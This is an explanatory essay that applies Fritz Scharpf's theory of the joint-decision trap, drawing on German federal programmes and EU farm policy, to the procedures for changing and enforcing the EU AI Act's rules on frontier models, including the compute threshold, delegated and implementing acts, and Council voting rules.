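# Joint decision-making and the oversight of frontier AI: when shared powers produce deadlock, and how deadlocks have been broken

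## How a requirement of joint agreement can trap governments

In some political systems with more than one level of government, the central government can legislate on its own authority. In others it needs the consent of the governments below it, an arrangement that political scientists call joint decision-making. In Germany, for example, much federal law needs votes from the governments of the sixteen states, the Länder, and European Union (EU) laws need votes from the member governments. Joint decision-making stops the centre from overriding its members, but it can also leave all of them with weak policies that nobody can later correct. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf named this outcome the "joint-decision trap".

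Governments have only recently begun to make joint decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets common rules for these models across the Union. Member governments negotiated it with the European Parliament and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and would have to negotiate most changes to its text the same way. The technology changes from month to month, so if Scharpf's account is right and applies here, an early compromise on its oversight could outlive the conditions in which it made sense.

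### Consent from every government

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had neither grown into a federal state nor fallen apart. He had already studied the programmes that Germany's federal government and the Länder planned and paid for together. He thought these programmes resembled the Community's farm policy because both kept up spending that no longer served its original goals. He traced the defects to two conditions. Central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

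Scharpf's comparison of two upper chambers shows what it means for governments to take part directly in decisions. A US senator represents the voters of a state and depends on them for re-election. In the Bundesrat, Germany's federal chamber, the governments of the Länder (states) hold the votes, and they have interests that their voters need not share, such as keeping their powers and administrative routines. A proposal that would benefit the citizens of every Land can therefore fail because the Land governments would lose some control. National governments are in the same position in the Council, where they vote on EU laws.

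Scharpf's findings in Germany suggest that a better voting rule would not by itself end the practice of unanimity. Officials there worked towards near-unanimity even in fields where the law let a majority decide, and Länder that stood to gain from a proposal would not vote with the federal government while several others still objected. A small group of governments meets repeatedly to make uniform rules that bind all of them. A government that helps to outvote a neighbour today may be in the minority at the next meeting, so if it dislikes risk it will prefer a habit under which nobody outvotes anybody. The ministries in charge of each policy field also wanted a united front against finance ministers and parliamentary budget committees. As a result, the federal government lost the chance to assemble a bare majority by playing some Länder off against others.

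Scharpf allowed for exceptions. Winning everyone over may take too much effort when there are very many members, and the habit of seeking consensus may never form when the centre can bargain with each member separately. But the habit has lasted in the EU through several enlargements. The Council can now pass most laws by qualified majority (55% of the member states with 65% of the Union's population). Even so, Scharpf (2016) observed in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* that governments in the Council generally look for consensus, and that the commissioners do the same before they send a proposal there.

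Governments' concern for their own powers also explains why the arrangement is a trap and not just slow. During the 1970s the German federal government needed help from the Länder against unemployment and inflation. The Länder never flatly refused, since a refusal might have turned their veto into a public issue. They compromised on the policy and gained money and more control over how the federal government used its new responsibilities. The federal government was under pressure for results and went along. Each deal made sense to both sides at the time but left the federal government less able to act alone. In the Community, the governments most sceptical of integration were similarly more willing to accept an unwelcome policy than a weaker veto.

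Scharpf's definition of the trap covers both the policies and the institution that produces them. The policies inherently tend to be worse than a unitary government of similar size and resources could achieve. Yet the institution is a "local optimum" for everyone with the power to change it. Each of them would lose by a small reform, so no series of small reforms can end the trap. Ending it would take a large reform with short-term losses for many or all participants, a shock from outside, or a collapse in performance. Scharpf thought this unlikely but not impossible, and he denied that he was describing a deterministic world.

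### The default condition

Economists tend to think well of unanimity because nobody will consent to an agreement that leaves them worse off, so whatever passes should help some participants and harm none. Scharpf objected that this reasoning overlooks what applies if the participants reach no agreement, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had called the default condition.

When governments first consider a common policy, failure to agree usually means that each goes on acting alone. A government that refuses loses nothing it already has, so governments sign only if they expect to gain or if others pay them to join. Scharpf thought that this might explain the satisfaction and optimism of the early years, both in the Community and in the German programmes. Once the common policy exists, the voting rule stays the same, but failure to agree now leaves that policy in force. A single government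 that still prefers it can keep it in place for everybody, even as circumstances change and the policy fits them less and less well.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Its acceptance rule comes from the theory of veto players, the actors who must consent to any change in the law. Ganghof and Schulze explain the theory in *Institutionen und Vetospieler* using tax rates. Each actor has an ideal point, such as a rate of 50 per cent, and tries to bring the law as close to it as possible.

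Suppose three governments are negotiating a safety rule whose strictness is measured upwards from 0, which means no rule. They want strictness 2, 5 and 9. No rule exists yet, so the default is 0, and each government accepts any rule at least as close to its preferred strictness as 0 is. The government that wants 2 will accept up to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. Likewise, the government that wants 5 will accept up to 10, and the one that wants 9 will accept up to 18. The strictest possible rule is therefore 4 if all three must agree and 10 if two are enough. These are upper limits, and where the rule ends up within them depends largely on who writes the proposal.

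Suppose they settle on 4. Some years later an accident has made everyone more cautious, and the three governments now want 3, 9 and 13. The default is now the existing rule of 4 instead of 0. The government that wants 3 rejects anything above 4 because it would be further from its preference, while the other two reject anything below 4. Under unanimity the rule therefore stays at 4, even though all three governments want more than they did before.

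The governments might have the same wishes but a different default, because an earlier law provides that a rule of 8 will start on a fixed date unless they agree on something else. The government that wants 3 would welcome any lower figure, but the one that wants 9 will accept only rules between 8 and 10, and the one that wants 13 only rules from 8 upwards. The rule therefore stays at 8, far above what the most reluctant government wants. That government's veto doesn't help it, because a veto can only stop a departure from 8.

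| Wishes of the three governments | Default | Rules that all three accept | Rules that at least two accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 0 (no rule) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| 3, 9, 13 | 4 (existing rule) | 4 only | 4 to 14 |
| 3, 9, 13 | 8 (rule due to start) | 8 only | 8 to 10 |

A veto protects the default, whether strict or lax. In this simple model, unanimity rules out any change as long as the default lies between the weakest and strictest rules that the governments want. The usual complaint about unanimity is that it produces the lowest common denominator, the rule that the participant least willing to change things will still accept. That fits the first row of the table, where the least willing government also wants the weakest rule. In the last row, the governments that refuse to move want a strict rule. Because a veto protects the default, a dispute over a starting date or an expiry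 clause can matter as much as one over the content of a law.

The default also determines who has to give way. Scharpf measured a participant's bargaining power by how much it would lose, compared with the others, if they failed to agree, and he pointed out that this power can shift quickly. In the euro crisis of 2010, the indebted states needed credit, so Germany, the largest creditor, could set strict conditions. In September 2015, Germany asked the other members to take in a share of the refugees. This time Germany needed the agreement more than they did, and its economic strength, if anything, weakened its appeal for solidarity.

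### Pre-emption and shared competence

The example has so far assumed that no government can depart from the common rule. In practice, a government that finds the rule too weak might adopt a stricter one at home. Whether it may do so depends on pre-emption, which means that a lower government loses its power to act once the higher level has taken over the field.

Federal constitutions usually allow concurrent jurisdiction, under which member governments may legislate in a field until federal law occupies it. Scharpf argued that members must lose this freedom if the whole purpose of a joint-decision system is to create a common market or to stop members from harming one another with their separate policies. They may then be unable to deal with an urgent problem on their own, even when they cannot agree on an effective joint response. Such a system can do worse than a unitary state of the same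 size. It may even do worse than a small state outside it, which has fewer resources but is free to use them.

In the example, full pre-emption holds every government at 4, including the one that wants 13. If the common rule set only a minimum, that government could go to 13 at home, and the deadlock would matter much less to its citizens, at least where the danger does not cross borders. The harm from a blocked joint decision therefore depends on how much freedom the common law leaves to the members.

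In EU law, a shared competence is a field in which both the EU and its member states may legislate, though the member states may act only as far as the EU has not. The term concerns which level may legislate on a subject, whereas joint decision concerns whose consent the higher level needs when it does so. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Scharpf wrote that German governments "share" authority when he meant that they exercise it together.

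Shared competence and joint decision-making can exist without each other. In the United States, Congress and the states share the power to legislate on many subjects, but Congress needs no state government's permission, since voters elect both of its houses directly. The EU's customs tariffs require a joint decision without shared competence, because member states cannot set their own tariffs but their ministers in the Council must approve the EU's. Rules for the EU's internal market, including the AI Act, involve both. The joint decision creates the trap, and shared competence makes it worse or milder depending on how much of the field the common rules pre-empt.

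### Bargaining and problem-solving

Governments that need one another's consent do not always end up with poor policy. Scharpf thought that much depended on how they negotiated. He considered confrontation, the attempt to impose a solution through power, nearly useless to anyone who wants change, because the reformer still needs the opponent's consent. It suits those who are happy with the status quo. It can also work for a country that threatens to leave, as Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher showed in the European Community, but few members can make that threat credibly.

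That leaves two styles, bargaining and problem-solving. In bargaining, each government pursues its own gain and agrees only if the result is at least as good for it as no agreement. Walking away is acceptable. In problem-solving, the participants pursue a common goal, so open refusal to co-operate is hard to justify. They either disregard their own gains and losses or settle them separately, by rules of fairness agreed beforehand, which keeps disputes over who pays out of the discussion of what would work best. Problem-solving need not be friendlier than bargaining, because people who believe in a common goal can still fight bitterly over what it is.

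In the second row of the table, the rule stands at 4, and the governments want 3, 9 and 13. A move to 9 would put the reluctant government five steps further from its wish and bring each of the other two five steps closer. If a step were worth the same sum of money to each of them, the two could pay the reluctant government for its five steps and still come out ahead. Negotiators often strike such bargains, through side payments or through package deals in which a government gives way on one subject and gains on another. But when a government with a veto can be compensated for its consent, it has reason to hold up a sensible policy merely to improve its share.

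Scharpf also described three situations in which payments cannot secure agreement. In the first, a government cannot easily put a price on what it would lose, such as national sovereignty, the autonomy of a Land, an ideological conviction or the routines of its own administration. In the second, the costs of a policy are certain and easy to assign, while its benefits are spread thinly and may never arrive, so nobody knows how much compensation would be right or who should provide it. Safety rules often look like this, since a company can calculate what compliance costs but nobody can identify the accidents that the rules prevented. In the third, the governments are sharing out a loss and have no surplus from which to compensate anyone. Each tries to avoid its own part, and they may fail to notice that together they are making the loss bigger. In all three situations, bargaining governments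 will pass up a policy that would have left them better off as a group.

Governments cannot easily switch to problem-solving because it requires each of them to accept sacrifices now and trust that the others will do the same when their turn comes. Scharpf found such trust mainly where people shared a sense of danger, as in the smaller European states, and he mentioned Austria and Finland, where people still remembered internal conflict. Elsewhere trust is fragile, because an honest disagreement about the direction of joint policy is easily mistaken for a breach of faith, and retaliation then produces the bad faith that was suspected. Economic growth helps because everyone is gaining, which makes it easier to agree on rules of fairness.

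But those rules tend to be crude and hard to revise. The Community had tolerated unequal budget contributions on the understanding that Germany gained most from the common market in industrial goods. When the same rules applied to Britain, the British thought them unfair, and governments turned from seeking a just solution to hard bargaining. They agreed on makeshift adjustments in 1984 only because Britain threatened to leave and the farm policy was close to bankruptcy. Scharpf suspected that joint-decision systems tend to shift to bargaining and remain there. He blamed the poor policies on the combination of unanimity and bargaining, and thought a group that could maintain a problem-solving style would have a good chance of escaping the trap even if every member kept its veto.

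### What Scharpf revised in 2006

Scharpf wrote the theory in 1983 and 1984, before the Community began its programme of market-opening laws to complete the internal market by 1992. By the time the English article came out, governments had committed themselves to that programme, but he still doubted that more majority voting would make much difference. In *Community and Autonomy* (2010), he admitted that he had failed to foresee the surge of legislation that followed.

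Scharpf responded in a 2006 article, *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited*. He kept the mechanism but narrowed where it applies by separating three modes of governing in the EU. In the intergovernmental mode, national governments decide among themselves and each has a veto, as when they amend the EU's treaties. The joint-decision mode covers ordinary legislation, in which the Commission proposes a law and both the Parliament and the Council must approve it. In the supranational-hierarchical mode, an EU body decides alone, as the Commission does when it enforces competition law, the European Central Bank when it sets interest rates, and the Court of Justice when it interprets the treaties. An earlier version of the scheme, in *Notes Toward a Theory of Multilevel Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 2000), also included mutual adjustment, where governments act separately but take account of what the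 others are doing.

The joint-decision mode differs from plain negotiation between governments because the Commission makes agreement easier to reach. Twenty-seven governments form 351 pairs, and if each government had to consult every other, most proposals would never reach a vote. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, so negotiations begin with a single text, written by specialised staff who have an interest in finding a version that enough governments can accept. But an idea that the Commission does not take up goes no further, so Scharpf later proposed letting governments and groups in the Parliament introduce bills as well. Good drafting helps governments find an agreement only when there is one that all of them prefer to the default.

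The trap does not apply in the hierarchical mode. When the Commission forbids a cartel, no member government votes on the decision, so none can block it or demand concessions in return for its consent. Scharpf counted this as a real capacity for effective action, with two qualifications. The mandates are mostly narrow, and the governments wrote them by joint decision. The governments also often need joint agreement to undo what an EU body has decided alone. To correct the Court's reading of a treaty, they need a unanimous amendment and ratification in every member state. The ruling stands until then, so the national veto that once protected national rules from common ones now protects the ruling. Scharpf regarded this as a serious problem for democracy because voters cannot remove the judges.

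Scharpf also refined his expectations for ordinary legislation, which again depend on what happens if governments fail to agree. Under free-trade law, a country may normally keep out a product that fails its own safety rules. Without common product rules, differing national standards continue to obstruct trade, which all the governments have a reason to end. Those with high standards can refuse a weak common rule and keep their own protection in the meantime. But a country cannot turn away imports because foreign workers or rivers had less protection when the goods were made. Governments with low standards therefore gain from the absence of common production rules and have a reason to prolong it. For these reasons, Scharpf expected governments to agree on strict product rules much more easily than on strict production rules.

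### Deadlock and weak agreement

By 2010 Scharpf had rejected many readers' interpretation of the original article, that EU negotiations would end either in nothing or in the lowest common denominator. He wrote that the institutional conditions, even when they hold, do not always lead to blockage or minimal compromises. In 2016 he added that those who promote European laws often find ways to get more than the least willing government would have offered. In *The EU's Decision Traps* (2011), edited by the political scientist Gerda Falkner, specialists tested the theory in nine areas of EU policy and collected many ways out, or exits. According to a review by Leiren, Scharpf concluded there that his model stood, but he accepted that it should treat the Court and the Commission as strategic actors, and that one cannot simply deduce what governments want from their economic and institutional interests.

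The collection is better evidence that governments can escape the trap than that they often do. Leiren pointed out that, with few exceptions, the contributors examined only cases in which the outcome they wanted to explain had occurred, and that most did not consider rival explanations. A set of cases made up almost entirely of escapes cannot show how often governments fail to escape.

In a deadlock the participants take no decision and the default applies, which may be a strict rule, like the 8 in the example, but in a weak agreement they take a decision that falls short of what most of them wanted. The rule of 4 was a weak agreement when the governments adopted it, though it was still better than nothing for two of them and no worse for the third. It became a trap when two of the governments came to want much more, the third refused, and none of them would give up its veto to change the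 procedure.

A weak law on its own is thus poor evidence of a trap, because it may be that none of the governments wanted a strict one. To show that the requirement of joint consent was responsible, one has to show that enough governments preferred a different rule to pass it under an easier procedure, and that a refusal stopped them.

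## Who has to agree before the EU can change its frontier AI rules

Who has to agree before the EU can act on frontier AI depends on the decision. One has to know whose consent a rule needed before blaming its weakness on the need for joint consent. A change to the EU's treaties needs all 27 member governments, and an amendment to the AI Act normally needs at least 15. Governments have no vote when the Commission fines a company over its model.

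Amendments to the Act in July 2026 changed some of these procedures. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended Act article by article.

### What the Act requires of the largest models

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products. An AI system is one of those products, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, give information about it to the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

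Frontier models fall into a stricter legal category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 55 gives their providers four more duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article sets no level of risk at which a company must stop and requires no licence before release. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, a more detailed text that the AI Office helped draw up, or by other adequate means.

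A model belongs in the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

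The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. It may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The courts can review the Commission's decisions. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expected providers below the threshold to contest such designations, and warned that rich providers could use the courts to delay the stricter rules.

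### Amending the treaties or the Act

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets the usual procedure for changing the treaties. A member government, the Parliament or the Commission can propose a change, but all the governments must agree to it and every member state must then ratify it. For example, the EU would need this procedure to take over national security or to rewrite the voting rules for ordinary laws.

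The EU passed the AI Act under its existing treaties. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows common rules for the internal market. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), cites the same article. Laws based on this article go through co-decision, officially the "ordinary legislative procedure", in which the Parliament and the Council must both approve a Commission proposal. They can ask the Commission to make a proposal, but it may refuse if it gives reasons.

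Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council usually agree on a text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, before either institution takes its final vote. The Parliament then adopts the agreed text as its position at first reading, and the law passes once the Council approves that position. The July 2026 amendments followed this procedure, as the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) records.

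In the Council, a qualified majority requires 55 per cent of the 27 member states, which means at least 15 governments, and they must also represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any 13 governments can block a law, as can four or more that together represent over 35 per cent of the population.

The four-country minimum for blocking a law limits the power of the largest members. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the population and could otherwise stop any law the other 24 wanted. They need a fourth country to join them, but it can be as small as Malta. The 13 smallest countries can block a law through their number alone, with about a tenth of the population.

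Under a stricter voting rule in Article 293 TFEU, the Council must be unanimous to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will. Suppose the Commission proposes a safety rule of 6 on the strictness scale used earlier, and 26 governments prefer 8 while one prefers 6. If the Commission won't change its text, that one government can limit the others to a choice between 6 and no new law. A single government can therefore veto an amendment, but only when the Commission also opposes it.

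In practice the Commission can revise its proposal at any time, and often does to get a law through. The unanimity rule also does not apply in conciliation, where delegates of the Parliament and the Council try to agree on a bill after two readings. If co-decision fails, the existing Act continues to apply, including any obligations already scheduled to take effect later.

### Changing the threshold without a new law

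The Commission can update some of the Act's details by delegated act, which Novelli and colleagues describe as a measure that supplements or changes non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must change the 10²⁵ threshold this way when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have become more efficient.

The Commission has to consult experts from the member states but doesn't need their approval. Once it has adopted the act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs 20 governments representing 65 per cent of the population, which is more than it needs to pass a law. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Under co-decision, the existing rule stays in place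 unless a large enough majority agrees to change it, whereas here the Commission's new rule takes effect unless a large enough majority objects. Eight governments that accept the new rule can therefore prevent the Council from objecting.

Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

The threshold can become outdated by covering too few models or too many. Novelli and colleagues were concerned in 2024 that smaller models were becoming more capable, so a dangerous one might fall below the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Earlier in the year, the Commission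 had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities in a note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The amended Act of July 2026 still contained the 10²⁵ figure.

The Commission had yet to propose a new number, so no government was withholding its consent. The result looks like the outdated policies Scharpf described, but the cause is different. Governments that want a new number can press the Commission to act, but they cannot write the delegated act themselves.

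The Commission's power is also narrow. It can use delegated acts to change the threshold, the criteria for designating models and the lists of required documents, but not to add a fifth duty to Article 55 or raise the maximum fine.

### Committee votes on implementing acts

When a law needs uniform procedures across the EU, the Commission can set them by implementing act. A committee with one representative from each member state votes on the draft, again by qualified majority. Article 98 of the AI Act applies the rules for this process in Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011.

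The Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority supports and may not adopt one that a qualified majority opposes. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt the draft. It may not do so immediately if 14 or more governments oppose the draft, or if the draft concerns certain subjects, such as human health or safety. The Commission can then amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee of more senior representatives. If that committee has no qualified majority either way, the Commission may adopt the draft. An abstention therefore helps the Commission, whereas in the Council it helps those who want to block a law.

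The Commission has already used the procedure for frontier AI, to adopt an implementing regulation on how to evaluate models and conduct fining proceedings. The regulation records that the committee's opinion supported it. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

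Codes of practice no longer go to this committee. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and make it generally valid throughout the EU. The amendments removed that option on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission alone now assesses whether a code is adequate, although it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states are represented. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may replace the code with binding common rules, and the committee votes on those rules.

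### Enforcement against models and systems

Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, and it delegates the work to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to reduce a risk and have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Cooley notes that these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

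The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, but if it does nothing, they cannot enforce the model rules themselves.

The AI Office also has sole charge of many AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The July 2026 amendments extended this to cases where one company makes the model and another in the same group makes the system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces that extension to the Council's negotiating position, so the governments had asked for a wider central power. They also kept exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems that police, border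 authorities and banks provide.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with the law, supervise most other AI systems. One of these authorities can start an EU-wide ban without first winning a vote. If a company fails to correct a system that breaks the rules, the authority can ban it from the national market and must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the ban counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified within six months of the original notice.

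### What member states may still regulate

The internal market is a shared competence, so what member states may still regulate depends on how much the AI Act covers. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A national licence for releasing frontier models would probably conflict with the Act, because the Act already sets the conditions for putting those models on the EU market.

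Article 114 TFEU has a narrow exception for new national rules. The state must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that state, and the Commission must approve the measure. A frontier model available everywhere hardly poses a problem specific to one country.

Member states may still protect workers more strongly than the Act does when employers use AI, and their criminal law still applies. It is less clear whether they could regulate training and testing before a model's release. Article 2(8) places that work outside the Act, which suggests that they could, but the preamble's mention of development leaves some doubt.

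The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state decides these matters for itself, and a common EU position on military AI would normally require unanimity.

### The decision rules compared

| Decision | Legal basis | Who proposes | Who can block it, and with what majority | Without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the treaties | Art. 48 TEU | A government, the Parliament or the Commission | Any one member state | The treaties stay as they are |
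| Amending the AI Act | Arts. 114, 293 and 294 TFEU | The Commission | 13 governments; four with over 35% of the population; one, if the Commission opposes the change; a majority in the Parliament | The Act stays, including its future start dates |
| Changing the 10²⁵ threshold | Arts. 51(3) and 97 AI Act | The Commission | 20 governments with 65% of the population, or 361 members of the Parliament | The old figure stays if the Commission does nothing; its new figure takes effect if nobody objects |
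| Implementing acts | Art. 98 AI Act | The Commission | 15 governments with 65% of the population; 14 can force an appeal | The Commission may usually adopt its draft |
| Enforcement against model providers | Arts. 88–93 and 101 AI Act | The Commission | No government; the Court of Justice can annul | The model stays on the market |
| Enforcement against systems under the AI Office | Arts. 75–75d AI Act | The AI Office | No government; the Court of Justice can annul | The system stays on the market |
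| Enforcement against other AI systems | Arts. 79–81 AI Act | A national authority | The Commission, if it finds the measure unjustified | After three months without objection, the measure stands |
| Military and national-security uses | Art. 2(3) AI Act | Each government for itself | No other government | National law applies |

Scharpf's two conditions are that member governments must consent directly and that their agreement must be nearly unanimous. Treaty change meets both, as would a common EU policy on military AI. Amending the AI Act requires governments' direct consent but only partly meets the condition of near-unanimity. Fifteen governments can outvote twelve if they represent enough people, but the Council's habit of seeking consensus and the rule on altering Commission proposals push it closer to unanimity.

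Implementing acts come less close to meeting the two conditions, because governments vote on them but the Commission can still act if the governments don't reach a decision. The threshold and the enforcement of the model rules meet neither condition. They resemble Scharpf's hierarchical mode, in which an EU body decides alone. National military decisions also meet neither condition, because there is no central decision.

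The Commission can therefore do a good deal to keep frontier oversight up to date without the governments' consent. It can decide which models count as frontier models, judge whether a code of practice is good enough and punish a provider that breaks the rules. A licence before release, a new duty in Article 55 or a rule for models still in training would need an amendment to the Act, which a minority of governments could hold up. The other governments could do little on their own, at least for models already on the market, because the Act largely pre-empts stricter national rules.

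## German joint programmes and the attempts to untangle them

Scharpf built his theory on the joint programmes of West Germany's federal government and the Länder in the 1970s. German politicians later tried to escape the trap by separating the powers of the two levels, so that each could act without the other's consent. Both the programmes and the reforms often disappointed their designers, but the need for consent was not always the cause.

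### The joint tasks of 1969

In the 1960s many West Germans thought the Länder (states) were too small or too poor for some of their responsibilities. Fewer young people went on to secondary school and university than in other modern countries, hospitals needed modernising, and the Länder outbid one another with subsidies to attract industry. The federal government already gave grants in some of these fields, but lawyers doubted whether the constitution, the Basic Law, let it attach conditions.

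Amending the Basic Law takes two thirds of the votes in both the Bundesrat and the Bundestag, the elected federal parliament. The two largest political groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), governed together from 1966 to 1969 and could reach that majority. Their 1969 amendments created three "joint tasks", which the federal government and the Länder would plan and finance together: building universities, aiding weak regional economies and modernising agriculture. The amendments also allowed the federal government to subsidise Länder investment in hospitals, housing and urban transport, and allowed the two levels to make agreements on education and research. One proposal for supervising AI in Germany would make it another joint task.

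According to Scharpf, the programmes' share of federal spending grew from 6.8 per cent in 1970 to 11.2 per cent in 1977. He and his colleagues Reissert and Schnabel studied how the governments made decisions in them. Scharpf derived the theory from these studies, so they are more useful as illustrations of it than as tests.

### Education, regional aid and money by head count

The governments first tried to agree on a national education plan. The early drafts were progressive, and the federal coalition of the SPD and the Liberals openly took the progressive side. But the plan needed the agreement of nine of the eleven Land premiers (heads of government), so any three could stop it. Officials kept weakening the drafts while public enthusiasm faded and, after 1974, money ran short. The governments gave up in 1982, having also missed the targets for expanding education that progressives and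 conservatives shared.

The voting rule let opponents veto the plan, but they opposed it because the parties disagreed about schools. Little federal money was at stake, so neither side had much to lose by fighting. Having no plan was also fairly harmless, because each Land kept its own school policy and a progressive Land could still reform its schools.

Regional aid fits the theory better, because the governments agreed at the start. They chose the areas to support by economic criteria and statistical analysis, and most of these areas lay along the border with the communist East or had little industry. After 1974, recession hit old industrial regions that had been too prosperous to qualify. Unemployment there rose well above the level in many of the rural areas that received aid, yet the Länder could not agree to move the money.

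The old recipients kept their subsidies, and the federal government had to find extra money instead, first for regions that depended on the car industry and later for the Saar, the steel regions and Bremen. With both old and new recipients offering aid, the Länder were again competing to attract mobile companies, a contest the programme had been meant to stop. Party conflict doesn't explain this, and a shortage of money should have made it more urgent to move the existing funds. A unitary government would also have found it awkward to take subsidies away from voters, but the governments of the recipient regions could not have vetoed the change.

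In most programmes the Länder shared federal money by head count, which avoided arguments about need. Where equal shares were impossible, they expected each Land to receive at least as much as before. The agriculture ministers could not redistribute farm investment aid even after their own planning group found that it favoured the large farms of the north over the small and hill farms of the south.

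Hospital building shows a different defect. Hospitals could charge their full running costs to the health insurers, and the joint programme reimbursed all their investment. No Land wanted to forfeit its share of the federal money, so building went on even where there were enough hospitals. The need for agreement helps to explain why the money was distributed by head count, but the overspending had more to do with who paid. Hospitals paid none of the cost of building, and each level of government could take credit for a new hospital while paying only part of it.

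By 1983 the joint programmes' share of federal spending had fallen to 7.4 per cent, and in 1984 hospital finance left the system. The Länder put up little resistance to the cuts. Some rich Länder had decided they would do better on their own. The poor ones had gained little because money was shared out by population, and during the recession some could not afford the contribution required to receive federal money. A joint programme was easier to cut once few of the governments involved thought they gained from it. Officials and interest groups in each field continued to defend the remaining programmes.

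### Farm prices in the European Community

Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy. France had productive farms and low food prices, and wanted to sell to the whole Community. German farmers feared this competition unless prices stayed at the high German level. After long negotiations, both governments got what they wanted. The Community opened its market to French farmers but set minimum prices close to the German ones, protected those prices with import levies, and promised to buy whatever farmers could not sell at them.

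Farmers responded by producing more than Europeans would buy. Scharpf put the cost of the subsidies at over 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976, almost 12 billion in 1980 and 16.5 billion in 1984, when they made up 65 per cent of all Community spending. Even so, many small farmers remained poor, because high prices give the most help to farmers with the most to sell. The common market did not survive intact either, because governments used levies and subsidies at their borders to stop farm prices from moving with exchange rates.

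The unanimity rule helps to explain why the Community's policy of high farm prices lasted after its costs had become clear. An agriculture minister could regard the subsidies as free because the money came from the Community, and a finance minister who wanted to cut them needed every other government's consent. The rule cannot explain why the Community chose high prices in the first place. Germany, which paid the most into the budget, had insisted on them for reasons that Scharpf acknowledged had nothing to do with the rule.

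In 1984 the Community needed a larger share of national value-added tax to avoid bankruptcy. That also required a unanimous vote, so Britain and Germany, the two large net contributors, could demand savings in return. The voting rule had not changed, but failure to agree now meant a budget crisis. The governments adopted fairly generous milk quotas and began to dismantle the border payments. Germany then compensated its own farmers from national funds, with the Community's approval. This suggests that the German government still wanted to protect farm incomes, and that unanimity was not the only reason the policy had lasted.

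### The failed commission of 2003–04

In Germany, attention shifted from the joint programmes to the Bundesrat's veto over federal laws. According to the Bundestag (2026), 56.6 per cent of new federal laws between 1990 and 1994 needed the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundesrat could only object to the rest, and the Bundestag can override an objection.

Federal laws most often needed the Bundesrat's consent because of Article 84 of the Basic Law. The Länder carry out most federal laws, and Article 84 required their consent whenever a law told their authorities how to do so. Burkhart and Manow (2006), in *Was bringt die Föderalismusreform?*, explain that the Constitutional Court had extended this consent to the whole law, including its policy content. A Bundesrat majority could therefore reject a law for reasons unrelated to administration. Risse (2007), in *Zur Entwicklung der Zustimmungsbedürftigkeit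 von Bundesgesetzen nach der Föderalismusreform 2006*, calls it a legend that the premiers traded away their own parliaments' powers in return for such vetoes, a claim made in some accounts.

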